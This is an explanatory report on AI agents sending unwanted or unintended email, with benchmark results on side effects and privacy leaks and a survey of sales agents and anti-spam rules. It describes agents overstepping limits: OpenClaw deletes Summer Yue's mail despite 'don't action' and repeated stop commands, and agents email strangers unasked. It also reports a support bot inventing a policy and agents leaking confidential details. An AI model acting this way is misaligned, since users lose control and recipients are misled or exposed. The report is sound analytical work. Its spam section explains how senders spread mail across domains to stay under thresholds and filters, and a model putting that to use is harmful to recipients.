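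Boyd concluded that OpenClaw "wasn't buggy. It was dangerous." Its creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that it was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understand the risks. He blamed the main security breaches on users who hadn't read the guidelines. But Boyd doesn't mention an attacker, so his case may not have been a security breach. The Star also quotes a security researcher, Kasimir Schulz, on the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, contact with the outside world and exposure to untrusted content. That combination makes an agent easy to attack, but it doesn't explain why OpenClaw messaged Boyd's wife.

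If the agent had only been allowed to write drafts, Boyd would have found 500 unwanted drafts and nobody else would have received anything. Chat services rarely seem to offer a draft-only permission, but two simple limits in code could have given much of the same protection. A list of permitted recipients containing only Boyd would have kept the messages from reaching his wife and his contacts. A cap of, say, 20 messages an hour would have given him time to switch the agent off. If the cap were set a little above the number of messages a person normally sends, it would rarely block messages the user wanted to send.

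### A goal that implied contact: the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment run by Sage, a non-profit. Several AI agents, each with a computer and a Google Workspace account, work towards goals the organisers set. On Christmas Day 2025, the goal was "Do random acts of kindness." One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, sent thank-you letters to well-known programmers, including Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go.

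In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) reconstructed the sequence from the experiment's transcripts. The agent found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had typed the address into Gmail by 18:37 UTC, added the subject line by 18:39, and added six paragraphs of praise by 18:42. A minute later it reported that it had clicked Send, and it confirmed this by checking that its Sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59.

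The agent's work stopped and restarted several times, and each time its notes recorded that the email was still unsent. A person who read those notes would have had about six minutes to intervene. The agent checked whether the email had gone out, but not whether Pike would want it.

Pike responded in a public post that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry. The agent's log lists two earlier recipients that day, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who also created programming languages.

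According to the organisers, quoted in It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents took the goal to mean sending "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". After complaints from van Rossum and another programmer, Dan Abramov, the agents began designing ways to ask for consent first. The hundreds must cover several agents or a longer period, because the agent that wrote to Pike had only 59 messages in its Sent folder at that point.

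Adam Binksmith, who co-created the AI Village, told Willison that the organisers hadn't "really grappled with" the problem because the agents had emailed few people until recently. The organisers then changed the agents' prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited email. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted very little of people's time, but he conceded that the organisers should probably have made the change sooner, when the agents emailed organisations as part of an earlier goal to reduce poverty. In a November post, the organisers had described how four Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims, and most were sent to made-up addresses, which kept many of them from reaching anyone.

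This is a borderline case of an unintended send. The organisers deliberately gave the agents email accounts to run a shop or plan an event, but had not yet told them to leave strangers alone. An office could easily make the same mistake. If the consultant tells her agent to "get the contract signed by Friday", it might write to the client, then his manager, then his company's lawyer.

A reviewer would probably have stopped the letter to Pike, because she could have seen without any checking that a machine was about to thank a stranger. But a draft-only permission wouldn't have forced such a review, because the agents used Gmail's ordinary website, where such permissions don't apply. Willison first thought that the organisers should take away the agents' email accounts instead of relying on a prompt, then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could sign up for webmail elsewhere.

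Agents have continued to write to strangers. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* relays a New York Times report about Cameron Berg, a researcher who had published a paper on whether language models report having experiences. He received an email from "Isabella Cognita", an agent running on Claude Opus 5. Whether the email was unintended depends on what the person running the agent wanted it to do.

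### No review stage: Cursor's login policy

Anysphere makes Cursor, an AI program for writing code. In April 2025, users noticed that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed customer support and soon got a reply written by an AI program and signed "Sam". The reply said that Cursor allowed one device per subscription "as a core security feature", but no such policy existed.

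According to CCStartup's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), the user had no reason to suspect this, and other users on Reddit took the reply as official confirmation of a new rule. Many of them worked on several computers every day. Fortune reports that a wave of cancellations followed before it became clear that the policy was invented.

The closest source for the wording is a Reddit post, which eWeek notes has since disappeared. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* states only that the reply "reportedly" led to cancellations. None of these accounts gives the number of customers who received the false answer or the number who left because of it.

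Unlike Boyd's contacts, this customer had asked for a reply. The company wanted to answer, and the reply went to the right person. Only the content was wrong, so a recipient list or an hourly cap would have made no difference.

If the program had only been able to save drafts, an employee would have had to read the reply before sending it. She might still have sent it, because the invented policy explained a real problem customers were having. To reject it, she would have needed to know the login rules or ask an engineer. In Biro's experiment, even physicians, who were experts in the subject, missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts.

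A support desk has one advantage over the physicians. Many customers reported the same problem, so the program would probably have put the same false policy into many drafts, and one employee who recognised the error could have warned the rest. If ten employees each reviewed one such draft, and each independently had a one in three chance of noticing it, the chance that all ten missed it would be (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. One employee reviewing all ten drafts would give much less protection, because if she believed the policy the first time, she would probably believe it again.

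### An approval rule kept in the prompt: Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (her posts, quoted in Willison, 2026). The same routine had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

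OpenClaw began deleting mail from her real inbox. Her screenshot shows it running a series of commands, including one with a comment saying it would bin everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. It carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she shut down its processes there.

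Yue says this happened because the agent lost her instruction when its software compressed its working memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. During a long task, the window fills up with the user's messages, the commands the agent has run and their results. When it is nearly full, the software replaces the older text with a summary, a process called compaction.

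Suppose the summary reads, "The user wants to clear out her inbox. Keep mail from these senders. Older newsletters can go." Each sentence is a fair description of the task, but the summary leaves out that the user wants to approve each step. From then on, the model works from a text that asks it to clear the inbox and doesn't mention approval. (The real summary isn't public, so this one is only an illustration.)

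This also explains why weeks of testing didn't reveal the problem. The test inbox was too small to fill the context window, so the instruction always stayed in it. The consultant could make the same mistake by trying an agent on 20 messages, finding that it always waits for her, and then giving it eight years of mail.

It isn't clear why Yue's later messages had no effect, since they were new and compaction normally affects older text. Perhaps the software passed them to the model only after a run of commands had finished. Either way, "stop" was just more text for the model to interpret, while shutting down the program worked at once.

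Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says the agent "attempted to delete" emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, which has an AI-generated summary, says hundreds were deleted. Yue's own posts describe deleted mail but don't mention any sent mail, so a retelling in which the agent sent messages goes beyond what she reported. The command in her screenshot moves mail to the bin, from which people can usually restore it. The claim that compaction played a role also depends on her account, since nobody has published the agent's full log.

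A draft-only permission might not have saved her mail, because Outlook's version also allows deletion. But an agent that only makes suggestions can work with read-only permission.

A draft-only permission protects against this failure when the action is sending. Suppose the consultant tells her agent to answer 40 messages but to send nothing until she has read the replies, and compaction removes the second half of the sentence. With a draft-only permission, the agent will leave 40 drafts instead of sending the replies before she has read them. An approval dialog would also hold the replies. Software can also repeat a standing rule to the model at every step so that compaction can't remove or change it, though the model may still not follow the rule.

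The AI Village's remedy has this weakness. The organisers told their agents in a prompt not to send unsolicited email, and Binksmith reported that the agents had followed the instruction so far. Yue's agent had also followed her instructions in her test inbox, so early compliance doesn't show that the Village's agents will continue to comply.

### How often agents take the wrong action

Tests on invented mailboxes can count mistakes that real users might never report. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) used an artificial office with 500 emails, 300 calendar events, a customer database and other records. Agents received 690 tasks, such as forwarding last week's emails on a subject to a colleague. Each task had one correct outcome. After the agent finished, a program compared the office's records with that outcome and recorded a "side effect" if the agent had changed something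 it shouldn't have.

GPT-4, the best model in the 2024 test, completed 43% of the tasks and caused side effects in 26%. A common error was inventing an email address. When a task required emailing Fatima, GPT-4 wrote to fatima@example.com instead of looking up her real address. The 26% includes side effects of all kinds, not just misdirected email. Side effects occurred in only 6% of the email-only tasks, compared with 54% of the website analytics tasks, where GPT-4 often drew a chart for the wrong dates.

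The results are much better now. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, tested 24 models on a corrected version of the benchmark.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with side effects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024 test) | 43% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 38.3% | 44.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 3.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% |

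The best models now rarely send email to the wrong address. Styles and Miller saw GPT-5.5 use a made-up example address only once. But small, cheap models still cause side effects in a large share of tasks, and a company that runs an agent on every incoming email has a financial reason to choose one.

By Styles and Miller's figures, Claude Fable 5 failed about 16 of the 690 tasks, and about 13 of those failures had side effects. In 2024, fewer than half of GPT-4's failures did. These figures don't support their conclusion that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. GPT-4 often failed because it didn't write its command in the required format, so nothing happened. Newer models rarely have that problem, and when they fail, they usually complete the wrong action. The total number of harmful mistakes has fallen sharply, but when an agent does fail, users can no longer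 expect it to have done nothing.

One of the remaining mistakes resembles sending a message nobody intended. In one task, the agent was told to check whether a colleague, Dmitri, had overdue work and to book a meeting with him if so. Dmitri had two tasks due that day and none overdue, but the agent booked the meeting anyway. If the consultant asks for a reminder to go out only if the client hasn't replied, a similar mistake would send the reminder even though the client had replied.

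The improvement since 2024 is probably smaller than it looks in the table. When Styles and Miller scored GPT-4 on both versions of the benchmark, correcting unfair tasks raised its result from 49% to 57%. (The 49% is higher than the original 43% because the model could retry after formatting errors.) The tasks and answers have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. A real mailbox is also larger and messier than one with 500 emails, and none of these tasks tests whether an assistant still follows an instruction after compaction in an inbox like Yue's.

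### Private details in the right person's inbox

An agent can email the right person at the user's request and still include something the user wouldn't have told them. Suppose the consultant asks her agent to tell the client that she can't make Thursday. The agent looks at her calendar and writes that she has a hospital appointment.

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models reveal private details in the messages they write, using 493 invented situations. In one, John asks an agent to help with an email to his manager, and the agent has learned that John is talking to other companies about a new job. The researchers prepared a record of everything the agent had read and done up to the last step, then had each model write the final message. Another model checked whether a reader could infer the private detail from that message.

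When writing messages, GPT-4 leaked private information in 26% of the situations and Claude 3 Sonnet in 38%. Yet when the researchers asked the same models whether sharing the information would be acceptable, GPT-4 answered correctly 98% of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet almost always.

Telling the models to protect privacy made little difference. Leakage fell by less than two percentage points for GPT-4 and rose slightly for Meta's Llama 3 70B. Shao and colleagues also found that a model could mention privacy in its reasoning and leak the information anyway. The instruction was still in the prompt when the model wrote the message, so compaction didn't cause these leaks.

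Those models are now old, but newer ones still leak private information in a harder test. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, which combined recent models with different agent software, on 936 tasks. The tasks spread information across programs such as Gmail, Slack and a calendar. In one, a recruiter asks the agent to send the hiring manager an update on a job candidate, and the agent includes a confidential background check. The agents could have completed every task using only the public information in it.

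Claude Opus 5 leaked something in 32.5% of the tasks when it ran in Claude Code and in 43.6% when it ran in OpenClaw. GPT-6 Astra leaked something in 36.9% of the tasks in OpenClaw and 45% in OpenAI's own agent software. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 94.4%, although it completed 99% of the tasks. When Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46% of them. An agent's handling a message discreetly once is therefore weak evidence that it will do so again.

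Guo and colleagues tried each task on another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, and kept only those in which it leaked, so these percentages don't mean that a third of Claude's emails contain a secret. They had also reworded the instructions to make leaks more likely, for example by asking for a briefing that a reader could understand on its own. Suppose an agent leaks in one of every 100 ordinary tasks. A benchmark made up only of the tasks where it leaked would give that agent a rate of 100% and a similar agent perhaps 50%. For the same reason, we can't conclude from Opus 5's 32.5% and GPT-4's 26% that models have become worse.

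The test is more informative about which details agents leak. On average, they leaked personal preferences in 84.7% of cases and booking details in 76.5%, compared with 29.4% for social security numbers and 17.1% for credit card information. The details agents leak most are also the hardest to block automatically, because a company's mail rules can catch a card number but not a mention of the consultant's hotel booking.

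Longer source material may add to the problem. In tests of GPT-5, *CI-Work* (2026) found that when the agent drew on longer documents, its messages included more of the information the recipient needed but also more private information. An agent that reads the whole thread and calendar before replying may therefore write a more useful answer but also reveal too much.

If an assistant can draft messages but not send them, the sender at least has a chance to remove a private detail. Checking the facts won't help her find it, because the detail is true. If a consultant's draft to a client mentions her hospital appointment on Thursday, her calendar will confirm the appointment. She has to consider whether the client should know about it.

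### Why incident reports can't give a rate

To work out how often agents send unwanted messages in real use, we would need two numbers:

rate = unintended sends / all messages sent by agents

Public reports give neither. They leave out the ordinary cases, since a consultant whose agent offers a client the wrong day will apologise and probably not publicise the mistake. If the client never finds out that an agent wrote the email, he will think she made the mistake herself. The cases that became public were unusual in some way. Pike is famous among programmers, Yue works on AI safety, and Boyd's agent sent 500 messages. Cursor's false policy spread because a customer posted it on Reddit.

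Incident databases depend on this coverage. The OECD monitor collects cases automatically from news reports. The AI Incident Database gave Yue's case a number on 18 June 2026, almost four months after it happened, and lists a single news article as its source. It also groups similar later cases under the first one as "variants", so ten more people could lose their mail in the same way without raising the count. A single incident can also involve anywhere from one email to hundreds.

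The total number of messages is just as hard to find. Companies such as Anthropic and Microsoft could count what their own agents send, but OpenClaw runs on its users' computers, so probably nobody has a complete figure for it.

A company could estimate how often its agent sends unwanted messages by asking a random sample of users to review the last ten messages it sent for them. If one message in 200 was unwanted, a sample of 1,000 users, or 10,000 messages, should contain about 50 unwanted ones. The users would have to check each message against its thread, which many of them didn't do the first time, and they would miss some of the same errors again.

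## Automated sales agents and the rules against spam

An outbound sales agent writes to strangers because its owner wants it to, whereas the AI Village's agents did so because nobody had told them not to. The sales agent finds potential buyers, writes to them unasked and follows up, with little or no human review. Reading every message first would use up most of the time saved. If an agent writes 1,000 messages a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes more than eight hours. Most of the checking therefore happens after sending, when mail providers filter the messages and recipients complain about them.

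### From a list of names to a booked meeting

Companies sell these agents as replacements for sales development representatives, the junior salespeople who look for prospects and arrange first meetings. Two of the best-known sellers are Artisan, which sells an agent named Ava, and 11x, which sells one named Alice. NeuronFeed, a directory of startups, lists Alice's tasks as finding prospects, adding information about them, writing to them through several channels, booking meetings and recording the results in the customer database.

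If the consultant used such an agent to find new clients, it would start by building a list, perhaps of operations managers at firms with 50 to 200 employees. Names and addresses come from data suppliers, public web pages and guesswork. If one employee's address is anna.berg@ followed by the firm's name, a colleague's address probably follows the same pattern. Some senders check their guesses by asking the mail server whether an address exists, without sending a message. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* forbids this for Outlook.com.

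Hutchinson (2026) reports in *LinkedIn implements restrictions on personal data access* that LinkedIn users can no longer download their connections' email addresses or current employers. This removes a small source of addresses, and mainly affects people who wanted to write to their own contacts, since the download never covered strangers.

The agent then researches each prospect. The newsletter Tech Rundown describes a separate tool for this, Clay, which gathers recent contact details and searches the web for prospects' interests or locations. For the consultant, the agent might find that a firm has just opened a second warehouse, and the language model would write the message around that. Mistakes in the research end up in the message, so if the warehouse belongs to another firm with a similar name, the agent will congratulate the prospect on a warehouse it doesn't own.

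Agents typically send from several mailboxes, often on domains that the seller has bought for the purpose. (A domain is the part of an address after the @ sign.) Each mailbox then sends only a little mail, and complaints do less damage to the seller's main domain. If a prospect doesn't answer within a few days, the agent writes again. With two follow-ups, a list of 1,000 people can receive 3,000 messages.

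When a person or another agent replies, the sales agent sorts the reply, answers simple questions and offers a time to meet.

The consultant could still review a sample, which is likely to catch mistakes the agent repeats but unlikely to catch one it makes about a single person. If 5% of the day's 1,000 messages contain an outdated price, a random sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The wrong warehouse appears in only one message, so the same sample has a 5% chance of including it.

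### What customers of 11x and Artisan got

When 11x announced a $50 million investment in late 2024, it claimed that Alice got three times the response rate of traditional sales representatives. The figure comes from the company itself and may include replies asking it to stop writing.

The press coverage of 11x is mostly about whether customers stayed. In March 2025, a TechCrunch investigation included the accusation that 11x was losing 70% to 80% of its new customers. According to OnlyCFO's *AI Company Accused of Fraud?*, the company replied that many early customers had left but that its retention was now 79%. This is gross revenue retention, the share of existing customers' revenue that a company keeps, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of customers lost. For example, if a company has ten customers and three of them pay 79% of its revenue, it can lose the other seven and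 still report 79% retention.

According to *When AI SDR Claims Don't Hold Up*, a blog post by the vendor Salesmotion, TechCrunch also reported an allegation that 11x had named ZoomInfo and Airtable as customers when they weren't. Tech Rundown notes that two other companies, Rho and Pleo, confirmed that they used 11x.

To judge how good the emails were, a buyer would need the number of meetings per 1,000 messages and the number of complaints. Even an accurate figure for the rate at which customers leave wouldn't show this, since customers can leave because of the price or because they expected too much.

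Artisan became known for its "Stop Hiring Humans" billboards, which appeared from October 2024. It had 35 employees and was looking for another 22, including salespeople, according to IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities*. Its chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, admitted that the slogan was mostly for attention. In September 2026, the company replaced it with "Be More Human", according to Spot and Web's *Dopo “Stop Hiring Humans”, Artisan cambia rotta* (2026).

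Around the turn of 2025–2026, Artisan's company page disappeared from LinkedIn, and users speculated that LinkedIn had banned it because its agents were spamming people. Carmichael-Jack confirmed the ban to TechCrunch but gave other reasons, according to Tom's Hardware Italia's *Perché LinkedIn aveva buttato fuori dalla sua rete la startup Artisan*. He said that LinkedIn objected to the use of its name on the Artisan website, and that it was concerned some of Artisan's data suppliers had scraped LinkedIn, using software to copy information from its pages against its terms.

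LinkedIn's email arrived on 19 December. After two weeks of talks, LinkedIn lifted its ban on Artisan, which had removed every mention of LinkedIn from its site and begun checking its suppliers. Carmichael-Jack said that very little of Artisan's data came from LinkedIn, and that more potential customers got in touch each day during the ban.

All of this is Artisan's account of the dispute. If it is right, LinkedIn acted over a trademark and the source of some data, not over unwanted AI mail.

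### Deliverability

Deliverability is the likelihood that a sender's mail reaches the inbox instead of being rejected or filed as spam. Mail providers begin by checking where a message came from, using three standards:

- SPF is a public list of the servers that a domain's owner allows to send its mail.
- DKIM adds a digital signature, which lets the provider verify the signing domain and detect later changes to the message.
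- DMARC checks that the domain in the visible From line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the domain's owner choose what providers should do with mail that fails.

These checks make it harder for a stranger to forge the consultant's address, but they don't test whether anyone wants her mail. A company that sells an outbound agent can pass all three by setting up its domains correctly.

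Email providers keep a reputation for each sender. According to its *FAQs*, Yahoo considers several factors, including the reputation of the sending server, the domain and the web addresses in the message. Recipients influence a sender's reputation when they click "report spam". Yahoo sends a copy of each complaint to senders who have signed up for its feedback service, and advises them to stop emailing the people who complained.

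### The bulk-sender rules

Google and Yahoo began enforcing rules for bulk senders in February 2024, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. The table combines Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* and Microsoft's policy page.

| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk sender | About 5,000 or more messages in 24 hours to personal Gmail accounts | "Significant volume", with no number | More than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com accounts |
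| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Unsubscribing | One click for marketing mail | One click for marketing mail | Easy to find and use |
| Time to act on it | 48 hours | 2 days | Not stated |
| Complaints | Below 0.1%, and never 0.3% or more | Below 0.3% | No ceiling stated |

Google counts all mail from a primary domain and its subdomains together. A sender who reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently.

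The complaint ceiling is low. The spam rate is

spam rate = spam reports / messages delivered

so if a sender delivers 1,000 messages to Gmail users in a day, one complaint gives a rate of 0.1%, which is already too high for Google's recommendation to stay below that figure. The third complaint breaks the ceiling, because it brings the rate to 0.3%, the level Google tells senders never to reach. The fourth takes the rate above 0.3%, and a bulk sender then loses access to mitigation, Google's help with delivery problems, until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row.

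Yahoo calculates a sender's complaint rate using only the messages that reached the inbox. If 600 of 1,000 messages reach the inbox and two people complain, the rate is 0.33%, although 0.2% of recipients complained. A sender whose mail often goes to the spam folder can therefore exceed a given rate with fewer complaints.

Since November 2025, Google has enforced its rules more strictly, with temporary and permanent rejections. It lists rejection as the penalty for faults such as missing authentication, and loss of mitigation as the penalty for a high spam rate. It also warns that delivery gets progressively worse as spam complaints rise, starting at a rate of 0.1%.

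Sources differ on what Outlook first does with bulk email that fails Microsoft's rules. On the day the rules took effect, BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported that Outlook would reject it. According to Microsoft's policy page, such mail goes to the junk folder first, and Outlook may reject it if the sender doesn't fix the problem. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains the rejection notice. Rejection is arguably better for an honest sender than the junk folder, because it comes with an error message that lets the sender correct the fault.

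Google also requires one-click unsubscribe only for marketing mail, and lets recipients decide what counts as marketing. An agent's message may look like a personal note and have no unsubscribe button. Google doesn't automatically reject such messages or mark them as spam, but it warns that recipients, who have no easy way to unsubscribe, are more likely to report them.

### Why sales agents can stay under the threshold

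Sales agents mostly write to people at work, but the rules mostly protect personal mailboxes. Google's guidelines don't apply to mail sent to Google Workspace accounts, which companies use. Microsoft's rules cover only its consumer services. In the comments under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, the company apparently replied that it has no plans yet to extend the rules to businesses, because their complicated mail systems can cause legitimate messages to fail DMARC.

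Even for personal mailboxes, an agent can easily stay below 5,000 messages a day. If it sends 40 a day from each of 25 mailboxes on different domains, it sends 1,000 in total, and no domain comes near the threshold. Yahoo's rules are harder to avoid this way because Yahoo publishes no threshold and also considers the content and the sending server when it reviews a sender. If messages from all 25 mailboxes link to the consultant's website, the web address connects them.

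Senders below the threshold can still end up in the spam folder, and companies run their own filters. But the best-known numbers, 5,000 messages and 0.3%, apply to relatively little of what a sales agent sends.

For the senders they cover, the rules also go beyond authentication and unsubscribing. Google requires bulk senders to avoid unwanted or unsolicited email. Yahoo recommends writing only to people who have specifically asked for the mail, and not buying lists. A first message to a stranger can't meet that standard, however well the agent has researched it. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* advises senders to keep to a volume that recipients expect, and most people expect no email from a company they have never heard of.

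### Filters that look for copies

Spammers used to send the same text to everyone, which made spam easier to catch. A filter can reduce a message to a short fingerprint and count how often that fingerprint turns up. Once enough people report copies of the message, the filter can block the rest.

Changing a name in each copy gives a different exact fingerprint, so filters can also measure how similar two messages are. One method is to list every run of three consecutive words in each message and calculate

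similarity = runs in both messages / runs in either message

A 100-word message contains 98 runs of three consecutive words. If two copies of a template differ only in the recipient's name and company, one word each and in separate places, six runs in each copy are different. The copies then share 92 of the 104 distinct runs they contain between them, a similarity of 88%, so the filter can easily match them.

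A language model can write each message from scratch, so two of its sales emails might make the same offer but share only five of their 191 distinct runs of text, a similarity of under 3%. Two unrelated business letters could score about the same. A spam filter could compare meaning instead of wording, but it would risk blocking mail that people want, because many honest firms also write to offer a meeting about warehouse costs.

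Complaint counts don't depend on a message's wording. If three people report three different messages from the same domain, the provider has three complaints against that domain. DKIM helps the provider count them because the signature connects the messages to one sender.

Spreading the mail over many domains weakens this method too. Suppose one recipient in 500 complains, and each domain sends 100 messages a day. A domain will get no complaints on about 82% of days (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82), and on a day with one complaint its rate will jump to 1%. The provider needs to collect data for longer or link the domains to one another before it can tell a bad sender from an unlucky one. By then the sender may have moved to new domains.

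### How much spam does AI write?

In a 2025 study, researchers from Columbia University and Barracuda, an email security company, estimated that AI wrote about 51% of the spam in their data by April 2025. For business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment, the figure was about 14%.

The researchers trained detectors to distinguish AI-written text from human writing. They assumed that people had written the messages sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used those messages to measure how often the detector wrongly blamed AI. The method needs this baseline because the share of messages a detector flags isn't the share that AI wrote. The two are related by

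true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags half of all messages, wrongly flags 5% of human ones and catches 90% of AI ones. The true share of AI messages is then 0.45/0.85, or about 53%. If newer models write more like people and the detector catches only 70% of their messages, the same flag rate implies a true share of about 69%. Old mail can be used to measure the false alarm rate, but not how well the detector recognises messages from models that didn't exist yet.

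The sample was mail that Barracuda had already identified as spam or an attack, so it excludes AI-written messages that got past its filters. A detector also can't reliably distinguish a message AI wrote from one a person wrote and had AI correct. Because the 51% is a share, it doesn't show whether the volume of spam grew, and spammers may have sent the same amount as before with better grammar. Nor does it show how much of the spam came from outbound sales agents, since fraudsters and sellers of fake medicines use language models too.

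### Consent and opting out

Anti-spam laws differ mainly in whether a sender needs permission before the first message. This question arises, for example, when a consultant's AI agent emails a purchasing manager the consultant has never dealt with, using a work address that contains her name.

In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allows sales email without the recipient's consent, but the sender details and subject line must be truthful, and the message must be identifiable as an advertisement. It must also include a postal address and a way to opt out, and the sender must act on an opt-out within ten business days. The Act has no exception for mail between businesses, so business recipients have the same right to stop the messages as consumers.

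Canada's anti-spam law, in force since 2014, requires consent before the first commercial message. Consent can be implied, for example if the manager's firm bought something from the consultant in the past two years. It can also be implied if the manager has published her address prominently, without a notice refusing unsolicited messages, and the message is relevant to her job. An agent that guessed her address couldn't rely on the published-address rule unless the address was also published.

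In the United Kingdom, the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations require consent for marketing email to individuals, with an exception for a firm's existing customers. "Individuals" includes sole traders and some partnerships, but not limited companies. A consultant may therefore email a manager at a limited company without consent, but must identify herself and provide an address for opting out. If the manager's work address contains her name, data protection law also gives the manager the right to object to marketing.

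The European Union's ePrivacy Directive requires consent for marketing email to natural persons, with an exception for existing customers, but lets member states set some of their own rules for email to companies. Germany generally requires consent for email to companies too. France allows it without consent if the message relates to the recipient's job and the recipient can object.

An agent with a worldwide list has to determine where each person is and sometimes the legal form of their business. An address ending in ".com" doesn't show either. A cautious owner could apply the Canadian or German rule to everyone, but could then write to very few strangers.

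These rules on marketing email apply in the same way whether a person or a program wrote the message. CAN-SPAM covers those who send a message and those who pay someone else to send it, so the consultant can't avoid responsibility by saying the agent sent the message. The EU directive mentions systems that work "without human intervention" in connection with automated calls, but it treats email the same way whether or not a person was involved.

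Automation matters more at other stages, such as collecting addresses and answering replies. CAN-SPAM provides for heavier penalties when an otherwise illegal message goes to an address that a program generated by trying combinations of names, letters or numbers, or collected from a website with a notice that it won't share addresses. Under the EU's AI Act, systems that interact directly with people must generally make clear that they are AI. That rule may cover an agent that answers a recipient's questions, but it wouldn't give the agent permission to contact the recipient in the first place.

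A sales pitch that is legal as an email can be illegal when an AI voice delivers it by phone. In 2024, the US communications regulator decided that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on automated calls, which requires prior consent for many such calls. 11x already sells a phone agent, and Artisan has announced that Ava will make calls too.

### Relevant mail in place of mass mail

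In a May 2026 blog post quoted by IBTimes UK, Carmichael-Jack wrote that Artisan's slogan was about the worst part of cold selling, "the email blasting, the template churn, the list-building tedium". The sellers argue that an agent can research each prospect properly, which no human team has time for, and that people would then get fewer irrelevant messages and more that they are glad to receive.

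This could be true of each message. An email that mentions the new warehouse and offers help with a problem it creates is more useful than one addressed to "Dear business owner". But lower costs also change how many people are worth writing to. If *p* is the chance that a recipient becomes a customer, *v* the profit from a customer and *c* the cost of a message, writing pays when

p × v > c

Suppose a customer is worth $2,000. If a salesperson earning $30 an hour spends ten minutes on each message, each one costs $5, so sending them is profitable only if more than one recipient in 400 buys. If an agent's messages cost ten cents each, that threshold falls to one in 20,000. The agent may describe each prospect's business accurately and still write to thousands who have no use for the offer, because each ignored message costs its owner only ten cents.

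Complaints add back some of the cost that automation saves. If one recipient in 1,000 complains, and each complaint costs the sender $500 by keeping other mail out of inboxes, the average cost of a message rises by 50 cents. The break-even point rises from one buyer in 20,000 recipients to about one in 3,300. That is still far below the one in 400 that a salesperson needs, and a sender who can replace a damaged domain cheaply will pay much less than $500 per complaint.

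A ceiling on the complaint rate also doesn't limit the total number of complaints. Suppose a salesperson sends 40 messages a day and one recipient in 200 complains, which makes one complaint every five days. An agent sends 1,000 better messages a day and only one recipient in 1,000 complains, which makes one complaint a day. The agent draws five times as many complaints, yet its rate of 0.1% is well under Google's ceiling of 0.3%, while the salesperson's rate of 0.5% is above it.

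Sellers could test whether researching each prospect makes their mail more welcome by splitting a list at random. Half the prospects would get an individually researched message and half a short, honest template, with the same number of follow-ups from equally good domains. Sellers would then compare meetings, opt-outs and complaints. A higher response rate alone, such as the one 11x claims, can't show that the mail is more welcome, because it leaves out recipients who were annoyed and didn't reply.

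This test would still measure only one company's mail. If 30 sellers each decide this month that the consultant is a good match and send her one message and two follow-ups, she will get 90 well-researched emails she didn't ask for.

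## When agents write to each other

A consultant who gets 90 sales emails a month might let her agent decline them. If a sales agent sent the pitch, it will probably answer her refusal, and her agent will then have another email to handle. The exchange can continue without a person reading any of it. This problem is older than language models, since two out-of-office autoresponders can also reply to each other.

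### Out-of-office replies and RFC 3834

In a mail loop, two programs keep answering each other's automatic replies. Suppose the consultant and her client are both on holiday, and each has a program that answers every message with "I'm away until Monday". His program answers her last email, hers answers his notice, and they keep replying to each other until the consultant or the client comes back or a mailbox fills up.

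Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, a proposed internet standard also known as RFC 3834, set out how automatic repliers should behave. His category of "personal responders" includes programs that analyse mail sent to one address and choose a reply accordingly. That describes an inbox agent with standing permission to send. The main rules against loops are:

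- An automatic reply should carry the line "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" in its header, the technical part of a message that mail programs read but usually don't display.
- A program shouldn't answer mail with an Auto-Submitted line, unless its value is "no".
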